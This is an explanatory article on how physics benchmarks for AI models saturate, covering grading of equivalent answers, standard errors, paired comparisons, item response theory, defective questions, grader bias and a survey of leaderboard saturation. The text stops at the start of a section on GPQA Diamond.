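# Saturation of physics benchmarks and the comparison of frontier reasoning models

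## Physics benchmarks and the meaning of saturation

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics questions and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The questions range from undergraduate exercises to calculations like those in current research papers. Developers report the scores when they release a model, and independent testers publish them in ranked lists called leaderboards. A benchmark is useful for comparison as long as better models reliably score higher. It is saturated when the best models all score about as high as the test allows, so the scores no longer distinguish them.

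In autumn 2026 the strongest models scored very differently on two benchmarks of research-level physics. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, CritPt, in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on its original version, 35.7%, according to the *CritPt Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On the second, *TheoPhysEval* by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems (98%). A Yale-led audit by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, concluded that CritPt's low scores are mostly an artefact of the test, which would mean that a model can score about a third on it while making few mistakes in physics.

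### From a question to a score

Most of these benchmarks consist of closed-ended questions, which have one definite final answer, such as a number, a formula or a choice from a list. Each question comes with a reference solution, the answer treated as correct. After the model responds, a grader, either a program or another language model, decides whether the final answer in the response matches the reference solution. The score is the share of answers that the grader accepts.

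Physics benchmarks usually grade only the final answer. In the six that Ansari and colleagues audited, a response is marked correct if it ends in the right answer, in any equivalent mathematical form, however it got there. A response can therefore earn full marks for a lucky guess, or none because of a slip in the last line of a sound derivation.

The difficulty lies in "any equivalent form". In one problem from PHYBench, a benchmark with problems up to Physics Olympiad level, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope around their middles. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

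The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top centre to each lower centre makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). If each lower ball pushes on the top one with force N, balancing the top ball's weight P requires 3N√(2/3) = P, which gives N = P/√6. The sideways part of each push is N/√3 = P/(3√2), and only the rope resists it. The rope, under tension T, pulls each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, for a total inward force of √3 T. Setting this equal to the sideways push gives T = P/(3√6).

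The reference solution is T = √6 P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives the same expression, so a physicist would accept either form.

A program may not recognize that two formulas are equivalent. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) aims to accept all equivalent forms, including factored and rearranged ones, and to reject only equations and decimal approximations. Its grader converts the answer and the reference to a standard form, draws each as a tree of symbols and operations, and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. An answer that needs no edits gets 100 points. In the paper's worked example, an answer with 2mv₀²/l where the reference has 4mv₀²/l gets 47 points, and counts as wrong under plain accuracy. But when Ansari and colleagues ran this grader on the rope problem, it gave the correct answer P/(3√6) zero points. Marking a correct answer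 wrong is a grader error. A benchmark error comes from a defective question or reference solution, and only a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference solution is a model error.

Other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which is better at recognizing rearranged formulas but can also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues avoided comparing formulas almost entirely by assigning a value to each symbol. One of their problems involves axions, hypothetical particles, turning into photons inside a solid. They specified the axion's mass, its velocity and how strongly it couples to light, and asked for the conversion rate as a number.

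### Repeated attempts

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so careful testers ask each question more than once. They summarise the results with mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts at each question, and pass@k, the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts.

Suppose two models each make four attempts at five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | mean@4 | pass@4 |
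|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12/20 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Correct attempts, model B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12/20 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |

The models tie on mean@4, but model A reliably answers two questions and fails on one, while model B can answer every question but none reliably. A user who asks once can expect roughly the mean@4 result. To get the pass@4 result, the user would need to ask four times and recognise the right answer. The gap can be large. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems, Ansari and colleagues measured a mean@4 of 61% and a pass@4 of 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before making any corrections.

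The labels vary across the field. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses pass@1 for accuracy averaged over repeated runs. Ansari and colleagues call the same quantity mean@5 for CritPt, with five runs per problem. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so the two measures coincide and each problem is worth two percentage points.

Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt on models without tools. TheoPhysEval tested agents, which are models combined with software that lets them use tools, in this case code and web search. The 35.7% and the 98% therefore come from tests with different tool access as well as different questions.

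### Images and held-out answers

Much of physics teaching relies on diagrams, but many benchmarks leave them out. PHYBench describes every situation in words. Ansari and colleagues dropped 549 image-dependent questions from the 1,401 in PRISM-Physics, a collection of advanced problems, and 28 from the 230 in HLE-Physics, the physics part of the broad, expert-written Humanity's Last Exam. Near-perfect scores on the remaining questions are evidence of how well models handle physics in words and formulas, but not of how well they read a circuit diagram.

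Mixing text-only questions with questions that include images can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to reasoning. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions from many subjects, and 272 of them include an image. Artificial Analysis sends only the text to models that cannot take images, but grades them on all 1,000 questions. A model that cannot take images and answers every text-only question correctly is therefore guaranteed a score of only 72.8%.

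Benchmarks also differ in how much of their material is public. Developers sometimes hold out questions or answers, meaning that they do not release them, to prevent contamination. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, which would let the model recall an answer instead of working it out. Outside physicists can read CritPt's questions, but its reference solutions are not public, so Artificial Analysis has to submit answers to a grading server that CritPt's developers maintain. PHYBench has 500 questions, but only 100 have public solutions.

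Outsiders cannot check an answer key that is kept secret. The reviewers who audited CritPt had to solve the problems themselves to establish the correct answers. Answers also do not always stay secret. A solution to one of the TheoPhysEval problems appeared in the literature soon after Chandra and colleagues finished their experiments.

### Saturation, stagnation and the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines saturation as a loss of discriminative power, the ability to show reliably that one model is better than another. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and those scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

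Five models that score 40% on a sound test have plenty of room to improve, and a new training method or access to tools may lift one of them well above the rest. If all five score 97%, none can gain more than three points.

Applying the definition requires knowing a benchmark's ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that reliable estimates rarely exist. They use the highest score any model has reached as an estimate, and build an index of saturation from leaderboard data. This is a reasonable way to find benchmarks whose top scores are close together. However, because the estimate rises as models improve, it cannot be used to determine whether scores clustered at 40% have room to rise.

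The relevant quantity for that question is the measured ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect solver could get given the flaws in the benchmark's questions, answer key and grader. For example, a test might have 100 questions, of which 25 have a wrong reference solution or lack a necessary assumption, and the grader might reject the correct answer to another 10. A perfect solver would score about 65%. Three models at 62%, 63% and 64% would appear to be getting more than a third of the physics wrong, but their scores would have almost no room to rise, so the benchmark is saturated by the definition above.

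A model can score above the measured ceiling. On an ambiguous question, it may happen to choose the convention the author intended. A model that had memorised a faulty answer key could even outscore the perfect solver, because it would reproduce the errors that the grader marks as correct.

The three highest entries on the original CritPt leaderboard, at 35.7%, 35.4% and 32.9%, are all Claude Fable 5.2 at different reasoning-effort settings. Their closeness is therefore not evidence that rival models have converged.

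Reaching human level is different from saturation. Qiu and colleagues gave PHYBench problems to 81 physics students at Peking University, 50 of whom had performed at gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad. The students averaged 61.9%, against 36.9% for the best model of early 2025. A model that matched the students would still have missed 38% of the questions, so a better model could have beaten it by a wide margin. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, experts with PhDs score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. Models scoring 70% and 85% would both beat the experts and still be easy to tell apart. Models can also get similar scores while remaining well below human performance.

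Human baselines also have practical problems. They depend on who takes the test and how long they spend on it, and for many benchmarks nobody has collected one. It is hard to see how anyone could collect one for research-level problems. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any single physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems.

Saturation can be good or bad, depending on its cause. Akhtar and colleagues call it a neutral phenomenon. If the test is valid and covers the skill it is meant to cover, scores clustered near the top mean that the models have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when models still differ in ways that matter, but the test is too small, too easy or too noisy to show those differences.

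At the release of CritPt v2, a revised version of CritPt, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Those models have mastered the 30 problems, so the problems add the same amount to each model's score and don't help rank them. Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40 in its overall index.

### The main benchmarks by level

The levels below are approximate. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), for instance, starts with undergraduate problems, although its purpose is to test research ability.

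| Level | Benchmark | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | UGPhysics | 5,520 text-only questions in its English part | Ansari and colleagues |
| Undergraduate | PHYSICS | University-level problems | Ansari and colleagues |
| Olympiad | PHYBench | 500 problems, from high school to olympiad | Qiu and colleagues |
| Olympiad | HiPhO | Recent high-school physics olympiads | Chandra and colleagues |
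| Graduate | GPQA Diamond | 198 science questions, including physics | Artificial Analysis |
| Graduate | HLE-Physics | 230 multiple-choice and short-answer questions | Ansari and colleagues |
| Research | TPBench | 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology | *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* |
| Research | CMT-Benchmark | 50 problems in condensed matter theory | Ansari and colleagues |
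| Research | CritPt | 71 challenges across about a dozen subfields | Epoch AI |
| Research | TheoPhysEval | 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics | Chandra and colleagues |

The level of a benchmark's problems is a poor predictor of how well models score on it. In February 2025, the models that the TPBench team tested failed to solve most of its research-level problems, and 20 months later an agent solved nearly all of TheoPhysEval. Difficulty does not easily explain the low scores on CritPt either, because Chandra and colleagues looked through both sets and judged their own problems to be more advanced on average than CritPt's.

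## Why small differences near a ceiling are hard to measure

With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of TheoPhysEval's 50 problems (98%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 (92%). With so few problems, the gap could be luck and isn't enough to rank the two agents. Another 50 problems of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores.

### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model's true accuracy, p, is the share of that pool it would answer correctly. Its benchmark score is an estimate of p, and the standard error is the typical size of the error in that estimate.

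To derive it, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average is p. A correct answer lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer lies p below the average and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

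SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Astra this gives √(0.98 × 0.02/50), or 2.0 percentage points. For Opus it gives √(0.92 × 0.08/50), or 3.8 points.

If two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the gap between Astra and Opus is therefore √(2.0² + 3.8²) = 4.3 points, and the six-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, a ratio called z. By convention, a difference is significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens only 5% of the time if the two models are equally good. Two equally good models would differ by 1.4 standard errors or more about 16% of the time.

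### Noise shrinks near 100%, but gaps shrink faster

On a 200-question test, the standard error is 3.5 points for a model that scores 50% and 1.0 point for one that scores 98%. Scores near the ceiling are more precise, but the differences between strong models shrink faster than the standard error does. If e is the error rate and n is the number of questions, the standard error near the ceiling is roughly √(e/n), while a model that halves the error rate gains only e/2. When e falls to a quarter of its former value, the standard error halves, but the gain from halving the error rate falls to a quarter.

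The number of questions needed to detect a gap follows from the standard error. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning that they would find a real difference four times out of five. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Because observed differences scatter around the true one, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher for 80% of them to clear that threshold. The true gap δ must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

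n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

Detecting a drop in error rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 questions per model (n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.10² = 196). Detecting a drop from 4% to 2%, also a halving, takes about 1,140 (n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196)/0.02² = 1,137).

| Accuracy of the two models | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap with 200 questions each (points) | Questions per model needed |
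|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 20 | 4.5 | 80 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 | 2.6 | 430 |
| 96% and 98% | 2 | 1.7 | 1,140 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | 1.2 | 2,300 |

In every row, one model makes half as many mistakes as the other, and this matters equally in each case to someone who has to catch the mistakes. Yet measuring the difference in the last row takes almost 30 times as many questions as in the first. The research-level benchmarks described earlier have between 50 and 71 problems.

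*SimGuide* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan around a user's preferences, gives an example of this loss. It made the same five comparisons between planning methods with three underlying models. All five differences were significant with Llama 3.3 70B, and three were with GPT-4o. Only two were significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where several methods got perfect scores on most tasks.

The formulas above also rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor near 100% on a small test. For Astra, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. If Astra had solved all 50 problems, the estimated standard error would have been zero, even though some uncertainty would remain.

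*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked 95% intervals against 80,000 simulated test results with known true accuracy. The intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The paper recommends using Bayesian intervals instead, or the Wilson interval, an older formula that never leaves the range from 0% to 100%. The Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6% for Astra and 81.2% to 96.8% for Opus. Even a perfect 50 out of 50 would give an interval starting at 92.9%, so it would not rule out an error rate of 7%.

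### Comparing answers question by question

The z of 1.4 treats the two agents as if they had taken different tests. In fact they attempted the same 50 problems, which allows a paired comparison. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, so the results break down like this:

| | Opus solved it | Opus failed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra solved it | 46 | 3 |
| Astra failed | 0 | 1 |

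McNemar's test uses only the three problems on which the agents' results differed, because the 47 on which they had the same result do not help to rank them. If the agents were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all three would favour the same agent is then 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, which is the exact two-sided p-value.

If the two agents differed on only three problems, the difference could not have been significant, however those problems split. Reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six problems, all favoring the same agent, because five give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06 and six give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. With Astra at 49, the other agent would have had to score 43 or lower.

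It may seem odd that pairing, which should sharpen a comparison, raised the p-value from 0.16 to 0.25. The reason is that the 0.16 came from the bell-curve approximation, which is too optimistic with so few errors. Pairing does lower the p-value when the method is otherwise the same:

| | Bell-curve approximation | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Paired | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The best estimate of the gap is still six points. The test is too small to confirm it, but that is not evidence that the agents are equally good. If the agents kept disagreeing at the same rate, a paired comparison would need about 120 problems for 80% power, while an unpaired one would need about 200 per agent.

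Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that those with similar overall scores usually do similarly on individual questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the smallest significant gap between typical models from 11 points to 8. A paired test needs the results for each question, but most leaderboards show only total scores.

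All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions that share a setup often are not, which makes the effective number of questions smaller than the actual number. Miller calculated that accounting for this dependence makes the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Linked physics problems can also be dependent. In one set of electronic-structure problems in TheoPhysEval, the agent GLM 5.3 made a sign error early on and carried it through the rest.

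### The information in a question

Some questions help to separate two models much more than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes this precise. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

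P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. One with much higher ability almost always succeeds.

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down θ. It depends on how much P changes when ability changes, and on how much the answer varies by chance. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P), as before. The information is the slope squared divided by the variance:

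I = [aP(1 − P)]²/[P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

A question that a model solves half the time provides 0.25a² of information about its ability. One that it solves 98% of the time provides 0.0196a², about a thirteenth as much. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains. Fifty questions that a model solves 98% of the time therefore measure its ability about as precisely as four that it solves half the time.

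A test that gives little information about ability can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose that all the questions on a test are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. Accuracies of 92% and 98% then correspond to abilities 1.45 units apart. On harder questions, where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger model would score 81% with the same difference in ability. With 50 questions, the gap in accuracy would be 3.4 standard errors on the harder test, compared with 1.4 on the easier one.

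Testers can also pick the most informative questions from an existing benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the past results of 102 models, then repeatedly gave each new model the remaining question that was most informative at the model's current estimated ability. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 selected questions kept rising.

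This evidence comes from small models in training. The method is limited at the frontier because it assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model solved. A new model that is better than the earlier ones soon reaches those questions, and the method can't tell which are harder. Wang also doubts that a few questions can give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the share of selected questions a model gets right is not an estimate of its score on the full benchmark, so that share shouldn't go on an ordinary leaderboard.

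A grade of right or wrong also leaves out most of the information in a response. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the rest of the response can still distinguish models. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, using only questions that the models had answered correctly. The researchers then used these comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder questions. Across 16 models, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone.

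In science and mathematics, the method was less dependable than in coding and cybersecurity, and it did no better than the saturated scores in four of the ten half-year periods tested. It also depends heavily on access to the model's reasoning, which the companies behind the strongest models often withhold. Without that reasoning, the average squared error in science rose from 0.27 to 0.94.

### Defective questions and the measured ceiling

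So far, a perfect solver would score 100%. Now suppose that a share d of the questions is defective. Let p be a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the rate at which the grader accepts its answers to the defective ones. The score is

s = (1 − d)p + dm

A perfect solver has p = 1, so the measured ceiling is 1 − d + dm. If 30% of the questions are defective and m is 10%, the ceiling is 73%.

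If m is the same for two models, subtracting their scores cancels the term dm and leaves a gap of (1 − d)(p₁ − p₂). Models with true accuracies of 96% and 98% would score 70.2% and 71.6% on this test, a gap of 1.4 points instead of 2. The noise also grows, because the variance p(1 − p) is much larger for scores around 70% than for scores near 100%. An unpaired comparison would need about 16,500 questions per model instead of 1,140.

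A paired comparison avoids most of this problem. If the stronger model solves every question the weaker one solves, and both get the same result on every defective question, the defective questions drop out of the comparison. The test then only has to be longer by a factor of 1/(1 − d), which in this example raises the number of questions from about 385 to about 550.

If m differs between the models, the gap gains an extra term, d(m₁ − m₂). If 30% of the questions are defective, a ten-point difference in m produces a three-point gap between models that are equally good at physics. Memorised answer keys or lucky guesses about conventions could cause the difference in m.

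Item response theory can help look for defective questions without solving them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version in which each question has an upper limit, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the reference solution. This limit should be close to 1 for a sound question. The average of the limits over all questions is the measured ceiling.

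One sign of a low limit is that stronger models match the reference answers less often than weaker ones do. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions, and ranked the questions by how strongly they showed it. They judged 95% of the top 200 to be mislabelled, but relied mainly on a language model, GPT-5.4, for that judgement. They did not attempt it for GPQA Diamond, whose questions are too specialised to judge without expertise.

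The approach is harder to apply to research-level physics. If no model matches the reference solution, the question may be defective or just too difficult. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to work through the problem.

### Graders that reject one model's answers more often

A grader can also reject correct answers. If it does so at a rate r, the score becomes

s = (1 − d)(1 − r)p + dm

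and the ceiling falls to (1 − d)(1 − r) + dm. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, d is 0.25, r is 10/75 and m is zero, which gives the same ceiling of 65%.

If r is the same for every model, it only shrinks the gaps between scores further. But models tend to write formulas differently. With a grader like PHYBench's, a model that usually leaves roots in the denominator, as in the rope problem's P/(3√6), could lose points that another model keeps.

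Suppose two models each answer 97% of the questions correctly and all the questions are sound, but the grader rejects 2% of the first model's correct answers and 8% of the second's. Their scores are 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.1% and 0.97 × 0.92 = 89.2%, a gap of almost six points between equally accurate models.

The order can also reverse. If the models' true accuracies are 98% and 95%, and the grader rejects 8% of the better model's correct answers and 2% of the other's, the scores are 90.2% and 93.1%. The weaker model scores higher when (1 − r₁)p₁ is less than (1 − r₂)p₂, where p is true accuracy, r is the share of correct answers rejected, and the better model is model 1. Near the ceiling, this happens when the difference in rejection rates is slightly larger than the true gap, so the closer the models are, the smaller the difference needed to reverse their order. A longer test does not help, because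 it measures the false gap more precisely.

These formulas leave out wrong answers that the grader accepts. Near the ceiling there are few wrong answers to accept, but at lower scores these errors matter. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) accounts for both these errors and correct answers that the grader rejects, and gives measured examples from MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice benchmark. On mathematics questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 0.3 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B but appeared 4.6 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge. On biology questions, it was truly 4.8 points ahead but appeared 12.7 points behind. Both false results were statistically significant.

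In the biology case, which is extreme, Mistral Large accepted Gemma's correct answers only nine percentage points more often than its wrong ones. A physics grader with a sound reference solution should do far better, but to compare models a few points apart, it would also have to treat them almost equally.

If testers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true accuracy. If the only grading error is rejecting correct answers and no questions are defective, p = s/(1 − r). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard version, which also accounts for wrong answers being accepted. But the rates have to be right for each model. When Fiedler used one set of rates for both models in biology, the correction made the comparison worse, and Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind. Another correction, which used human-checked answers from each model,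 restored the right order but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, three times its true size. Correcting a score can remove the bias but can't recover the lost precision, because it also multiplies the standard error.

### What repeated attempts can fix

Scores vary because a different set of questions would be easier or harder for a given model, and because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up to the score's total variance.

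Two hypothetical models each average 98% on a 50-question test. The first has a 98% chance of solving each question, while the second always solves the same 49 and fails the last. With one attempt per question, both have a standard error of 2.0 points. With five attempts per question, the first model's standard error falls to 0.9 points because all of its variation was between attempts. The second model's stays at 2.0 because it gets the same result every time. Miller warns against counting the 250 attempts as separate questions, which would give a standard error of 0.9 points for both models.

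Real models lie between these extremes. Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between attempts usually accounts for most of the noise, so averaging over attempts is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Repeated attempts at each question can lower the smallest detectable gap only so far. Miller considers a test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, on which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller used 1/9 for a variance that works out to 1/12, and so gives 13.2 and 7.5.) Even unlimited attempts would lower it only to 5.7 points, so detecting a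 smaller gap requires more questions.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, does not replace averaging over repeated attempts. The answers become more consistent, but the model may now always solve a question it used to solve 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to solve 40% of the time. Miller shows that this can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which averaging over attempts cannot remove.

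Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once and caution that a rerun could give different scores. In one of its four failures, for example, Opus repeatedly hit its output limit and gave no valid answer, yet it solved the same problem in the run without web access. On benchmarks in general, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026).

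A tester who wants to know which agent is better at these particular 50 problems only needs to run both many times. Wang makes the same point about important open problems, where one success needs no larger sample. But to conclude that one agent is better at theoretical physics, the tester also has to account for the choice of problems. The standard error does this only if the problems are a random sample, and TheoPhysEval's organisers invited experts they knew. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the calculated standard error.

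Repeated attempts don't correct for faulty reference solutions or uneven grading. A faulty reference solution causes a correct answer to be marked wrong every time. If the grader rejects 2% of one model's correct answers and 8% of another's, averaging over more attempts narrows the error bars but leaves the false six-point gap in place.

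## Surveys of benchmark leaderboards

By late 2025, nearly half of the widely used text benchmarks for language models no longer separated the leading models well, according to an ICML 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues. They measured saturation on 60 benchmarks and looked for the features that keep a benchmark useful for longer.

The survey began with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published between January 2022 and November 2025. To qualify, a benchmark from this list had to appear in at least five reports, consist only of text and have a reasonably current leaderboard. The team then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. None of the final 60 is devoted to physics, although GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam include physics questions. A group of 23 researchers recorded the scores of each benchmark's top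 five models. The analysis covers 14 benchmark properties, such as age, length and answer format.

### An index based on the top five scores

The saturation index S compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the noise in that gap:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the top five scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. SE is the usual standard error for the difference between two independent scores, except that √n replaces n, the number of questions, so a test with 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated only because their standard errors were tiny.

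On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. With 500 problems, SE is 3.4 points, so the one-point gap gives R = 0.30 and a very high S of 0.92.

Now take a test of 50 questions with top scores of 98%, 92%, 68%, 54% and 42%. (The first two are Astra's and Opus's scores on TheoPhysEval.) With √50 = 7.07, the calculation for the top five is:

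SE = √((0.0196 + 0.2436)/7.07) = 0.193

R = 0.56/0.193 = 2.90

S = exp(−8.4) ≈ 0.0002

For the top two alone, it is:

SE = √((0.0196 + 0.0736)/7.07) = 0.115

R = 0.06/0.115 = 0.52

S = exp(−0.27) ≈ 0.76

By this index, the test is almost entirely unsaturated, but the scores of its top two models are close enough to count as highly saturated. The choice of five models matters because a test can separate the group as a whole without separating its leaders. A buyer choosing between the two best models would want the figure for those two alone.

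The results also depend on the use of √n. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 3.9 points separated first place from fifth. With 1,000 questions, that is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, which would normally count as a significant difference, but only 0.51 of the enlarged standard errors. S is therefore 0.77, and LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, of which there are five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their results are therefore better evidence for which benchmarks are more saturated than for how many are saturated.

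The index also measures only clustering, and not whether the top scores are approaching the ceiling, which is the other half of the definition of saturation. LiveBench, whose developers update it regularly, had an S of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. It falls into the "very high saturation" category, although Akhtar and colleagues describe its results as stagnation.

### Age, length and secrecy

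Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues tested six expectations about which ones would hold up best:

| Expectation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests saturate more slowly | 56 public, 4 private | No detectable difference |
| Multilingual tests saturate more slowly | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Age largely explains the difference |
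| Human-written tests resist saturation better | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-curated tests did better, but the groups differ in age |
| Open-ended answers delay saturation | 28 closed-ended, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate more | All 60 | Some support for age, none for popularity once age is taken into account |
| Tests that don't reuse question templates resist saturation better | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

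In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects on saturation. Age alone had a modest effect. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, even if no questions leak into the training data. Their data are consistent with this but cannot establish it. Older tests were written for weaker models, so better models might solve them without such optimisation.

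The result for length is hard to interpret because length is part of the index. R² is proportional to √n, so a longer test gets a lower S even if the scores stay the same. With MATH-500's top scores, a test of 100 questions would have an S of 0.96 and a test of 10,000 would have an S of 0.68. Longer tests measure small differences more precisely, which follows from the formula for the standard error, but the survey adds little independent evidence for this. A regression on an index that leaves out n would be more informative.

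The finding on private tests rests on four benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been saturated, so that all 29 saturated benchmarks were public, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare proportions in small samples). The study's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is reasonable, but its claim to have rejected the expectation that private tests saturate less is too strong.

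Secrecy also makes scores easier to trust, which the index does not capture. Models may have memorised a public test, so saturation of a private one is better evidence that they have mastered its subject. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index in September, it doubled the weight of held-out material to 40% to make the index harder to game. It counts CritPt, whose solutions are unpublished, towards that 40%.

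Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the reasoning tests ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, stayed unsaturated for years. This is the survey's most encouraging result for physics, where experts write many of the tests. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are older, so the effect of expertise is hard to isolate. Errors in a benchmark can also hold scores down and make it look less saturated than it is. Humanity's Last Exam had an S of only 0.22, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place, but Ansari and colleagues audited rejected answers in its physics part and traced most of them to defects in the benchmark.

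Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 21 months older on average. The problems could have caused the saturation, or age could explain both, since older benchmarks have had more time to saturate and to attract scrutiny. The researchers left out benchmarks with images, so their results do not apply to physics questions that depend on a diagram.

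### GPQA Diamond

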